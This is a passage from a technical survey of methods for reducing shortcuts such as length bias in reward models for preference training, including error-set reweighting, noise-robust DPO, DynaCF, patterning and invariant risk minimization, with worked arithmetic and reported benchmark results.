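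With the length model's error set, as before, a factor of λ = 1.5 cancels the length bonus, while λ = 6 creates the reverse shortcut because the shorter response is then chosen in 80 percent of the weighted data. The larger factor also damages what the final model learns about quality. In the 667 pairs where the longer response is better, 533 labels are correct and 133 are wrong. Multiplying the wrong ones by 6 gives them a weight of 800, so the weighted data favor the worse response. Even a network that could judge quality perfectly would fit these data best by preferring the shorter, worse response in such pairs. The wrong labels outweigh the correct ones when λ exceeds 4, the ratio of correct to wrong labels. If only 10 percent of the labels were wrong, this threshold would be 9.

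A factor of 1.5 has a milder side effect. It removes the length bonus from a crude model, but it also adds a length penalty to a model that can measure quality. Because the errors are random, such a model gains nothing from length under standard training. After the reweighting, its best fit includes a penalty of log 1.5, or about 0.41, which compensates for longer responses really being better more often in this example.

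Random errors do much less damage under standard training. *ROPO* (2024) proves a formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to a language model itself instead of a separate reward model. If the true probability of preferring a response is P and annotators flip a fraction η of the labels, the best-fitting model predicts

P + (1 − 2P) · η.

When the true preference probability is P = 0.9 and a fraction η = 0.2 of labels are flipped, the model predicts 0.74. It is less confident, but it still ranks the right response first as long as η is below one half. Once training upweights an error set, an η below one half no longer guarantees the right ranking.

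### Losses that discount misranked pairs

The Bradley-Terry gradient already gives misranked pairs more weight, with 0.88 at a margin of −2 compared with 0.12 at a margin of 2. Just-train-twice also multiplies the weight of a misranked pair by λ if the identification model misranked the same pair, which is probably common early in the final model's training.

Methods for noisy preference labels push the other way. The simplest assume a known flip rate ε and correct the loss for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula for robust DPO:

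L_robust = [ (1 − ε) · L(chosen over rejected) − ε · L(rejected over chosen) ] / (1 − 2ε).

This formula treats all pairs alike. Other methods estimate which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the pair counts as usual, at w = ½ it has no effect, and at w = 0 its label is treated as reversed. A pair keeps w = 1 if the model's ranking matches its label or opposes it only mildly. Stronger opposition lowers w. *ROPO* also weights pairs individually, but according to Luo and colleagues it can only discard a label, not reverse it.

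The formulas imply the following gradient weights. A negative value pushes the model away from the recorded label.

| Training rule | Pair misranked by 2 | Pair ranked correctly by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Just-train-twice, λ = 6 | 5.28 | 0.12 |
| Loss corrected for 20% flipped labels | 1.21 | 0.45 |
| Reliability w = 0.75 for the misranked pair | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Reliability w = 0 for the misranked pair | −0.12 | 0.12 |

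Just-train-twice makes a misranked pair count about 44 times as much as a correctly ranked one, while the flip-rate correction lowers the ratio from 7.4 to 2.7. When the model and the annotator disagree, the first method assumes the model is more likely to be wrong, and the second assumes the annotator is. If the model has learned to rank responses by length, a noise-robust method will give less weight to pairs that conflict with that ranking, including the 267 correctly labelled ones that could help correct it.

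Luo and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the starting point. Their method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, and their guarantees require that fit to point in roughly the right direction. They note that it may not when the label flips depend on a feature of the responses. In a simulation close to the shortcut problem, they tied the wrong labels to a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the angle between the learned and true preference directions. The average angle was 0.59 radians with plain DPO, 0.57 with their method, and 0.15 with the correct labels. None of the robust methods they tested did better than 0.57, so discounting suspicious pairs hardly corrected the direction when label errors followed a feature.

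No method can also reliably tell from one label whether a close pair has been flipped. When the true margin is known and a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped, the best possible test still errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|margin|), which is 27 percent at a margin of 1 and 12 percent at a margin of 2. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every flipped label among n pairs requires margins that grow with log n.

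Results on a real language model were better, although the wrong labels were random. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 pairs after flipping 10, 20 or 30 percent of the labels. They measured win rates against a model trained by DPO on the original labels. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 45.9 to 34.5 percent as the flip rate rose from 10 to 30 percent, while the reliability method's stayed between 53 and 55 percent. The reliability method flagged only about 30 percent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 percent of the intact ones. The judge was a reward model, so the win rates are weak evidence of whether the method removed or reinforced a shortcut.

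### What reward models memorize

So far the identification model has been either a pure length model or a perfect judge of quality. Real reward models fall between the two, and they also memorize. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured how much a reward model's success on a pair depends on having trained on that pair.

They used two human preference datasets. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users, who rated answers by 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs, with all answers generated by a single model. On each dataset, they trained a one-billion-parameter reward model 25 times, leaving out a different set of users each time, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from 5. They then compared two averages for each pair:

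memorization = P(correct ranking, pair in training data) − P(correct ranking, pair not in training data).

If the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.95 when it has trained on the pair and 0.40 when it has not, the memorization score is 0.55. Most pairs had a high average probability in both cases, and strongly memorized pairs were rare.

To find out what the memorized pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated every response for 84 features, including length, tone, refusal and sycophancy, and added information from the datasets about users and models. They trained a small network to predict the averages from the differences between the two responses, and estimated each group of features' contribution to its predictions with Shapley values, a standard technique for dividing a prediction among its inputs. Larger numbers mean a larger average contribution:

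| Feature group | PRISM, trained-on pairs | PRISM, new pairs | Community Alignment, trained-on pairs | Community Alignment, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the human preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviors | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
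| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Length and complexity matter at least twice as much on new pairs as on training pairs. In Verhoeven and colleagues' explanation, the reward model learns that longer, more complex answers win and lowers its training loss by memorizing the exceptions, but it still applies the rule to new pairs. On PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorization scores often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word. The models also ranked compliant answers above refusals by default and had to memorize the cases in which users preferred the refusal.

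Much of the models' memorization was of easy pairs. A strong human preference raised the score far more on training pairs than on new ones. An ideal model would recognize an obvious winner without having trained on the pair, and would memorize only hard cases. On PRISM, this result is partly due to the training loss, which used the strength of users' preferences. The same pattern appears on Community Alignment, where preference strength was estimated afterward from other users' choices.

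Pairs about controversial political topics in PRISM tended to get middling scores whether or not they were in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues tentatively suggest that users would disagree about these pairs. If so, comparing a pair's scores with and without training on it could help separate contested pairs from exceptions to a rule, but not exceptions from labelling mistakes, since a network can memorize a mislabelled pair just as it memorizes a correctly labelled short answer.

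These findings are correlational, and the estimates for new pairs are noisy because each comes from only five runs. A smaller rerun on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, but much larger reward models may behave differently.

### Choosing the identification model

The study suggests that an identification model also needs early stopping when it is a reward model. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three epochs to study memorization, but accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after the first. When just-train-twice is applied to reward models, the identification model may need to stop before it completes a single pass through the data.

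Scoring each pair with a model that was not trained on it avoids the problem. A developer could divide the data into five parts, train five identification models on four parts each, and use each model to score the part it was not trained on. This requires five training runs instead of one. Dividing the data by annotator, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, prevents a model from scoring pairs from an annotator whose habits it learned in training. Automatic Feature Reweighting uses the same idea with a single held-out part.

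Held-out errors still include wrong labels, and their share rises as the identification model improves. After one epoch, the reward models in the memorization study ranked 65 percent of unseen pairs correctly on PRISM and 72 percent on Community Alignment. If 20 percent of labels were wrong at random and the models' own mistakes were independent of them, the error sets would look like this:

| Identification model's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 pairs | Mislabelled share of the errors |
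|---|---|---|
| 60% (length alone) | 400 | 33% |
| 65% | 350 | 43% |
| 72% | 280 | 62% |
| 80% (perfect judge of quality) | 200 | 100% |

These shares follow from the assumed noise, not from a count of actual mistakes in the two datasets. Still, they are a reason to use an identification model that learns the shortcut and little else. Choosing a somewhat smaller network may not achieve this, since the one- and three-billion-parameter models had difficulty with largely the same pairs.

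It may also learn the wrong shortcut. On PRISM, the strongest influence was which language model had written the response. The reward models favored the styles of some language models, and users mostly favored the same ones. An error set would therefore contain many pairs in which users preferred the answer from a usually weaker model. Extra weight on those pairs would reduce the reward model's reliance on style, but also teach it to give lower scores to models that usually write better answers.

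Sycophancy is a worse fit for these methods. It contributed little to the scores on either dataset, so few errors would involve it. However, the reward models did markedly worse on new pairs in which only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question. Because people had preferred the more sycophantic answer in these pairs, upweighting the errors would make the reward model more sycophantic.

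Some shortcuts produce no errors. *RM-R1* (2025) reports an accidental formatting difference in a subset that made up about 30 percent of the Skywork training data. Every rejected response in the subset contained a marker for the start of a chat turn, and no chosen response did. A network that learned to detect this marker would rank the entire subset correctly, leaving no errors to upweight, however well the identification model was chosen. *RM-R1* dropped the subset, which was possible because someone had noticed the marker.

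### Models that absorb the shortcut

A non-exhaustive literature search found no direct trial of just-train-twice or Learning from Failure on a text-only reward model. There is a variant of just-train-twice for reinforcement learning, but it belongs with the methods based on environments. The closest trials train a limited model alongside the main one.

In an early example for length, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied a product-of-experts method to reward models in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained two reward models, or experts, together on the same pairs and multiplied their scores. The main expert had seven billion parameters. The other had 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input obscured the text's meaning but not its length. The small expert was meant to learn the length shortcut so that the main expert wouldn't. After training,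 they discarded the small expert and used the main one to train the language model.

Suppose each expert's reward is the logarithm of its score, so that multiplying the scores adds the margins. Suppose also that the small expert has learned the best length bonus for the 1,000 pairs, 0.41, and that the main expert's margins are still zero. The combined margin is then 0.41 on the 600 aligned pairs and −0.41 on the 400 conflicting ones, which gives them gradient weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The total pull toward length is 600 × 0.4 = 240, and the total pull away from it is 400 × 0.6 = 240. These cancel, so training does not push the main expert to learn length. Each conflicting pair gets 1.5 times the weight of an aligned one. Just-train-twice would need someone to choose this factor, whereas here it comes from fitting the small expert to the data.

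This works only if the small expert learns only the shortcut, and Shen and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. When they varied the size of the experts, the supposedly bias-only expert's accuracy was always within one percentage point of the main expert's. With 7.1 billion parameters, the figures were 66.7 and 67.5 percent, respectively. Length alone may explain some of that accuracy, but the small expert could equally have learned real signs of quality, which training would then push the main expert less to learn.

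The measured improvements were mostly modest. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model, from 0.26 to 0.24 for another, and from 0.18 to 0.14 for a third. After reinforcement learning, answers were between 1 and 15 percent shorter than with an ordinary reward model. In a small human evaluation, the method had a win rate of 57 percent against ordinary RLHF, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues say the method reduces length bias but does not necessarily eliminate it.

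The method closest to Learning from Failure comes from work on reward models that judge answers about images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Devil Is in the Details* that such models often ignore the image. Models trained and tested without images lost only 1.2 points of accuracy on average when the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. These text-only models remained accurate when the chosen and rejected responses were equally long, so length was not the main reason for their accuracy.

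Li and colleagues trained the text-only model alongside the full one to find pairs that require the image. They weighted each pair as in Learning from Failure, using the text-only model as the biased network. They trained on each of three datasets and tested on the other two. Average accuracy across these six transfers rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, while accuracy within the training datasets fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent. The new reward models were also better than the standard ones at choosing the best of 64 generated answers on all three benchmarks, whichever dataset they had trained on.

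These weights handle wrong labels somewhat better than an error set does. If the text-only model misranks a pair by 2 and the full model ranks it correctly by 2, the pair gets a weight of 0.94. If both models misrank it by 2, as they might with a mislabelled pair, the weight is 0.5. Before weighting, the mislabelled pair's Bradley-Terry gradient is 7.4 times as large as the other pair's. Weighting cuts that ratio to about 4, so the mislabelled pair still has more influence on training.

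This is the best evidence that reweighting by a limited model's losses can improve a reward model, but the case was unusually favorable. The researchers already knew that the shortcut lay in the text, and they could keep the limited model from learning the intended task by withholding the image. The inputs to a text-only reward model can't be separated as cleanly. The closest equivalent would be to hide the prompt, which leaves length, formatting and tone visible in the response. But the limited model could still detect much real quality, such as clear writing or correct arithmetic, and it would miss sycophancy whenever the user's opinion appears only in the prompt.

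## Reweighting preference pairs by their measured effect

Knowing that a reward model misranked a pair isn't enough to predict what the model would learn if that pair had more weight in training. Three methods from 2026 try to measure this more directly. One changes the style of a response and records how far the margin moves. Another estimates how each training pair affects the losses on a benchmark. The third adjusts the weights until the trained model does well on a small target dataset. All three then train on weighted pairs, much as just-train-twice does, but weights don't always change what a large network learns.

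### When weights have an effect

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs they made no clear difference, even when 5 percent of the training labels were wrong. Removing some images of one class did have a lasting effect.

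The shape of the loss explains the result. The Bradley-Terry loss of a preference pair with a large margin m is approximately e^(−m). A weight of 6 makes it 6 · e^(−m) ≈ e^(−(m − 1.79)), which is the same as lowering the margin by 1.79. That matters when margins are around 2, but a network that can rank every training pair correctly keeps reducing its loss by increasing all the margins, and 1.79 is negligible next to a margin of 50. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this. For linear classifiers, weighted and standard training reach the same solution, which maximizes the smallest margin for a given parameter norm.

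*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training, as in Group DRO. It also proved the result for very wide neural networks trained with the squared loss. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to clearly worsen the fit to the training data. This agrees with the results on CelebA, where Group DRO did no better than standard training until Sagawa and colleagues stopped it early. For linear classifiers, Zhai and colleagues mention that reweighting can still have an effect if the loss falls more slowly as the margin m grows, such as 1/m^a for a positive a. A weight then rescales the margin instead of subtracting a constant from it, so its effect doesn't fade as margins grow. The three reward-model trials below all keep the Bradley-Terry loss.

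These theorems assume that training continues until the model fits every example. Reward models rarely train that long, and all three trials made a single pass through the data. Byrd and Lipton found that BERT, which developers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, needed more than 100 before the most extreme weights stopped having an effect, so one epoch is well within the period when weights matter. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models this period mathematically, though only for squared loss. Weights also have an effect when only the last layer is retrained. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies that setting, where the model has fewer adjustable parameters than examples and cannot fit them all.

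In just-train-twice, copying a pair six times differs slightly from giving it a weight of 6. With copies, the reward model trains on the pair six times in one epoch, so it has more chances to memorize the pair, including any mistake in its label. A weight instead enlarges a single gradient step.

Reweighting preference pairs can change a reward model without improving it. Zhai and colleagues point out that in real applications, reweighting has often failed to beat standard training even with early stopping.

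### DynaCF and sensitivity to surface edits

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) reduces the weight of pairs that the reward model seems to rank by style. Before training, a program makes several edited versions of each chosen response. For ordinary conversation, it removes Markdown, repeated sentences and filler, replaces flattering or overconfident phrases with neutral ones, and shortens the response if it is much longer than the rejected one. It edits mathematics and code more cautiously. The program discards any edit that changes too many words or removes a number from a mathematical or coding answer.

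During training, the current reward model scores the original pair and the edited versions. If m is the original margin and m_k is the margin after edit k, the sensitivity score is

s = average of |m − m_k| + μ · (fraction of edits with m_k < 0),

where μ sets the penalty for edits that leave the rejected response ahead. The pair's weight is then

w = max(0.1, 1 − γs), with γ = 1 in the main experiments.

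Suppose a pair has a margin of 1.2, and two edits change it to 1.1 and 0.9. The average change is 0.2, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.8. Another pair has a margin of 0.8, which falls to 0.3 without bullet points and to −0.3 after shortening. The average change is 0.8 and one of the two edits reverses the ranking, so the weight is below 0.2. If no edit passes the checks, a pair keeps its full weight.

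Reducing the weight of all 600 aligned pairs in the earlier 1,000-pair example to two thirds would balance them against the 400 conflicting ones. Apart from the overall scale of the loss, this is the same as raising the weight of the conflicting pairs to 1.5. DynaCF is more selective because an aligned pair loses little weight if the chosen response still beats the rejected one by a wide margin without its extra length or formatting.

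A drawback of the formula is that it can reduce the weight of conflicting pairs, because the penalty μ applies whenever the edited margin is negative, even if the original margin was negative too. If the reward model already ranks a good short answer below a long one, an edit that barely changes the margin still reduces the pair's weight, whereas just-train-twice would increase it. Very short, plain answers are less affected because they often contain nothing to edit. Liu, Miao and colleagues also edit only chosen responses, so they don't test whether a long rejected response scores well because of its style.

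They trained reward models of four and eight billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench, whose Hard split favors the wrong answer on length and formatting:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
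| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The smaller model gained 8.7 points on Hard and lost almost nothing on Easy. Accuracy also rose on Normal, where the two responses have the same style, which suggests that the model got better at judging content rather than just learning to prefer short answers. About half of its overall gain came from safety prompts, where accuracy rose from 80.5 to 88.7 percent, while accuracy on code rose by less than a point. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model improved from 63.5 to 66.1 percent and the larger one from 67.9 to 68.0. The published results don't show how much these figures vary between training runs. The method added about 12 percent overhead to training.

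The hand-written edits replace group labels. They require no annotation, but whoever writes them has to know which features to remove and how to remove them without damaging the answer. The rules cover length and Markdown, the two features that RM-Bench varies, so the benchmark is a favorable test. They can delete a flattering phrase, but not a false claim made to agree with the user.

### Weights computed too early

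Liu, Miao and colleagues also varied how often they recomputed the sensitivity scores, using the four-billion-parameter model:

| When they computed the scores | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Every 20% of training | 44.1% | 70.6% |
| Every 5% of training | 48.4% | 72.6% |
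| Throughout training | 50.0% | 73.1% |

**Weights fixed before training did worse than no reweighting.** An untrained reward model has not yet learned to prefer long or heavily formatted answers, so its reactions to the edits contain little information about the shortcut it will later learn. A single measurement after the warm-up, the first 5 percent of training, was still too early. Poor initial scores did little harm if they were recomputed during training. When Liu, Miao and colleagues skipped the warm-up but kept recomputing the scores, overall accuracy was 72.0 percent.

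This seems to count against just-train-twice, which fixes its error set before training the final model, but its identification model trains long enough to learn the shortcut, whereas the DynaCF models that produced the fixed scores had trained for at most 5 percent of an epoch. The table lacks the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to train a standard reward model for a full epoch, compute the scores once, and use them to train a second model from the beginning.

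Other results suggest that fixed weights can work. On Waterbirds, just-train-twice did better when Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues recomputed its error set rarely rather than often. *PriFT* (2026) compares two sources of token weights for supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to reproduce given answers. In an experiment on medical questions, weights from the original pretrained model worked better than weights from the model during training. A pretrained language model already assigns meaningful probabilities to tokens, but a new reward model has not yet learned any preferences to measure. The DynaCF result is therefore best read as a warning against taking weights from a model that has not yet learned the shortcut.

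### Patterning

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied a method called patterning to a nine-billion-parameter reward model. Patterning computes weights for the preference pairs once, after standard training. To do this, it estimates how the loss on each RM-Bench split would change if a particular training pair counted for slightly more. Retraining the model once for each of 74,508 pairs would take far too much compute, so the method bases its estimates on small random changes to a single trained model.

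Starting from the trained model, a sampling algorithm makes noisy training steps that keep the parameters close to their original values and the training loss low. Wang and colleagues recorded 400 such variants. For each one they measured the loss on the training pairs and on the three splits. The susceptibility of a split to pair j is

χ_j = −Cov( split loss, loss on pair j − average training loss ),

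where the covariance is taken across the variants. Suppose that in half of them a pair's loss is 0.1 above the average training loss and the Hard loss is 1.02, while in the other half the pair's loss is 0.1 below the average and the Hard loss is 0.98. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so the susceptibility is −0.002. The negative sign means that more weight on this pair should reduce the Hard loss.

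A covariance can predict the effect of a weight because extra weight on a pair favors variants with low loss on that pair. If those variants also tend to have low Hard loss, the expected Hard loss falls. For a very small change in weight, it falls at a rate proportional to the covariance.

The next step runs this calculation backward. The susceptibilities form a matrix with three rows, one for each split, and 74,508 columns, one for each pair. Wang and colleagues chose a target of (2, −1, −2), meaning that the Easy loss should rise and the Normal and Hard losses should fall. Since there are far more pairs than splits, many sets of weights could produce that change. The Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse χ⁺ selects the one with the smallest sum of squared changes:

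weight of pair j = 1 + α · (χ⁺ · target)_j,

where α sets the strength of the intervention. With only three pairs, one split and α = 1, the arithmetic is simple. If the susceptibilities are −2, 1 and 1 and the loss should fall by 1, the changes in weight are 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. The weights become 1.33, 0.83 and 0.83.

In the real data, the weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3 percent of them were negative. Wang and colleagues handled a negative weight by swapping the chosen and rejected responses, so the new model learned the opposite of the recorded preference in almost 4,000 pairs. These swaps change the training data itself, so the theorems about positive weights do not cover them. The method also makes much larger changes than its derivation allows, because the covariances predict the effect of tiny adjustments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the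 method's success at this strength is an experimental finding.

### Gains on Hard and losses on Easy

After retraining on the weighted data, the average accuracies over five runs were:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

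With three targets, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. The gain on Hard about matches the best reported for SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a trained model. The fall on Easy was expected because training targeted a higher loss there, but the model may have lost something useful if length was partly a valid feature in those pairs. Accuracy on Normal fell slightly, so there is no sign that the model became better at judging content. DynaCF improved accuracy on Hard by less, but it also raised accuracy on Normal and barely lowered it on Easy, although the two trials used different models and training data.

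The effect was also uneven. Accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent on Hard chat prompts but stayed at about 29 percent on Hard code prompts. A milder setting gained 9.2 points on Hard, lost 6.8 on Easy and left the RewardBench 2 score almost unchanged.

Much of the reweighting acted on length. Pairs tended to get lower weights the more the chosen response exceeded the rejected one in word count, with a correlation of −0.23. Formatting had weaker correlations, which nearly vanished among pairs of similar length. Wang and colleagues then tried weights based on length alone, with a strength derived from patterning's weights. In a single run, accuracy on Hard reached 72.0 percent, but Easy fell to 46.3 percent and RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. The model had learned the reverse shortcut, a preference for shorter responses. They did not tune the strength of this baseline, so the comparison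 doesn't establish that patterning is better than a well-chosen length correction, such as Group DRO with pairs grouped by word count.

Unlike error sets, susceptibilities can flag pairs that the model ranks correctly. One example is a subset of the Skywork data with stray chat markers in the rejected responses, apparently the one that *RM-R1* dropped. Patterning, which did not use the subset labels, gave this subset a slightly lower average weight than the dataset as a whole (0.92 against 0.97), because training on it helped Easy more than Hard. It gave an above-average weight of 1.05 to another subset, built to counteract style biases.

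### A failure on harmless questions

The largest side effect appeared on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is a helpful answer and the wrong one is a refusal. When the helpful answer also had the richer style, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favor of an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27. The weight was negative for 27 percent of them, and for those, the model was learning to prefer the refusal. Their length explained about 60 percent of the reduction in weight across the 2,112 pairs. Nearly all the pairs came from one collection of safety prompts, and almost all of those involved harmless requests.

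When Wang and colleagues reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the loss of accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. The intervention had treated length as a shortcut everywhere, including in pairs where the short response lost because it refused to help. An error set provides no comparable way to trace a failure to the pairs that caused it.

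The variant with fifteen targets addresses the same problem by dividing each split into five domains: chat, code, mathematics, prompts the model should refuse, and prompts it should answer. On harmless questions, Easy accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. But the gain on Hard was smaller, the share of swapped labels rose to 18.1 percent, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points.

### A method aimed at its own test

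The side information in patterning is RM-Bench itself. The method still depends on group labels, in the form of the three splits, but they belong to the benchmark and not to the training data. The same 1,327 prompts determine the weights and supply the main results. **Patterning is therefore aimed at the benchmark on which it is chiefly judged.**

This is less serious than training on the test answers. With three targets, the weights depend only on each pair's estimated effect on three average losses, which is too little information for the model to memorize individual answers. But it is enough to shift the training data toward RM-Bench's particular balance of long and short responses. Computing the weights on half of the prompts and testing on the other half would have removed part of the doubt.

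RewardBench 2 is the main check outside RM-Bench, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the target and the strength. Even so, neither variant in the table improved on standard training on RewardBench 2. The evidence outside RM-Bench shows only that patterning did limited damage.

Training other models with the same weights tests whether the weights reflect the data or only the model used to compute them. With the three-target weights, accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 points for a two-billion-parameter model from the same Gemma 2 family and by 13.6 for one with 27 billion. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, although the standard version of that model also did badly on Hard (46.6 percent) and had plenty of room to improve. The weights seem to depend partly on how a model family learns, so a developer who changes families may have to compute them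 again. Computing the original weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, while reusing them within the family required only ordinary retraining.

### Weights learned from a target dataset

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) replaces the benchmark with a small set of trusted preference pairs. The method starts with equal weights and trains a reward model for part of an epoch. It then calculates how the model's loss on the trusted pairs would change if each training pair had counted for slightly more. This derivative, called a metagradient, accounts for the intervening training steps. The method lowers the weight of pairs that increased the loss on the trusted pairs, raises the weight of pairs that reduced it, and repeats this over several training runs.

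With 6,796 trusted pairs on science, mathematics and coding, the loss on separate test pairs fell from 0.6631 to 0.5572. This means the geometric mean of the probability given to the chosen response rose from about 52 to 57 percent. When the researchers mixed in 10,000 pairs that a website had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, the average weight of those pairs fell during training, although the method had no labels identifying them.

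Weights from a model with half a billion parameters also improved models with up to seven billion. A simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text worked on pairs not used to learn it. The trusted pairs are also useful as ordinary training data, and the best results came from reserving 250 of them to guide the weights and training on the rest. The method can overfit. In one experiment with 3,000 trusted pairs, the test loss fell for the first few updates and then rose while the target loss kept falling.

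These experiments did not test for shortcuts. The target dataset replaces group labels, but it can have the same bias as the training data. If longer answers usually win in the target pairs too, a reward model can lower its target loss by relying on length. A target set in which length and quality are unrelated would steer the method toward correcting the shortcut, but someone would have to know that length was the problem to choose such pairs.

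The researchers compared their method with simpler ones that score each training pair once by its estimated effect on the target loss and keep only the highest-scoring pairs, instead of adjusting weights. Among the top tenth according to TracIn, a method that compares the gradients of training and target examples, the shorter response had won in 80.6 percent of pairs, twice its share in the full dataset. A factor of λ = 6 had produced almost exactly the same reversal in the 1,000 pairs. The reward model trained on this tenth had a test loss of 1.739, much worse than guessing, while keeping 90 percent of the pairs gave 0.643. The researchers consider a reversed length shortcut a plausible explanation, but they did not test it directly or examine how their own learned weights varied with length.

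## Invariance across environments

Invariant risk minimization compares parts of the data, called environments, instead of changing how much each pair counts in training, as the trials so far did. Suppose the longer response wins 70 percent of the time in one environment and 50 percent in another, while correct answers beat incorrect ones equally often in both. Because the advantage of length varies, there is reason to trust it less than correctness. The method doesn't require labeling pairs as aligned or conflicting, but it does require knowing which environment each pair comes from.

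### One predictor for every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows. In one country 80 percent of the cows stand on grass, and in another 90 percent do. A classifier that relies on grass would need a different rule in each country, but one that relies on the animal's shape could use the same rule in both.

To make this precise, they divide a network into a part Φ that computes features and a part w that turns the features into a prediction. The features are invariant if a single w is the best choice in every environment. Training then becomes a constrained problem:

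minimize over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimize R_e(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e separately.

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e. The constraint is hard to enforce because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and penalizes the network if a small change to w would lower the loss in any environment:

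minimize over Φ: Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ( dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ].

In a reward model Φ is the reward, so w multiplies every reward and therefore every margin. For a pair with margin m the Bradley-Terry loss becomes −log σ(w · m), and its derivative at w = 1 is −m · σ(−m). The penalty for environment e is therefore

λ · ( average of m · σ(−m) over the pairs in e )².

Correctly ranked pairs add positive terms to this average, and misranked pairs add negative ones. A positive average means larger margins would fit the environment better, and a negative average means smaller ones would. The penalty is zero when the margins have the right overall scale in every environment.

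Like the weights in the previous section, the penalty loses its effect if the network memorizes the data. A pair with a margin of 2 contributes 0.24 to the average, but one with a margin of 10 contributes only 0.0005. If every training pair has a large positive margin, the penalty is close to zero regardless of which features the model uses.

### Two pools of annotators

Suppose two pools of annotators each label 500 of the 1,000 preference pairs from the earlier sections. Pool A chooses the longer response in 350 pairs and pool B in 250, so the total is still 600. For a reward model that can only add a length bonus b, the average of m · σ(−m) in a pool is b · (p − σ(b)), where p is the share of the pool's pairs in which the longer response was chosen.

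| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 70% | 50% |
| Best length bonus for this pool alone | 0.85 | 0 |
| Average of m · σ(−m) at the standard bonus of 0.41 | +0.041 | −0.041 |

Standard training gives a bonus of 0.41, which is too small for pool A and too large for pool B. Both averages are zero only when the bonus is zero. The best bonus falls to 0.23 with λ = 10 and to 0.03 with λ = 100.

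Group DRO with the two pools as groups would also remove the bonus, because any bonus raises pool B's loss. But if pool B chose the longer response 60 percent of the time, Group DRO would minimize pool B's loss with a bonus of 0.41, while the exact form of invariant risk minimization would still require a bonus of zero. Arjovsky and colleagues describe this as extrapolating beyond the training environments. Invariant risk minimization could therefore help with data like MultiPref, where Ferrara and colleagues found that Group DRO by annotator did not shorten answers because all the annotators tended to prefer longer ones. It needs annotators who differ in how strongly they prefer length, but none has to prefer short answers.

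### Differences in label noise

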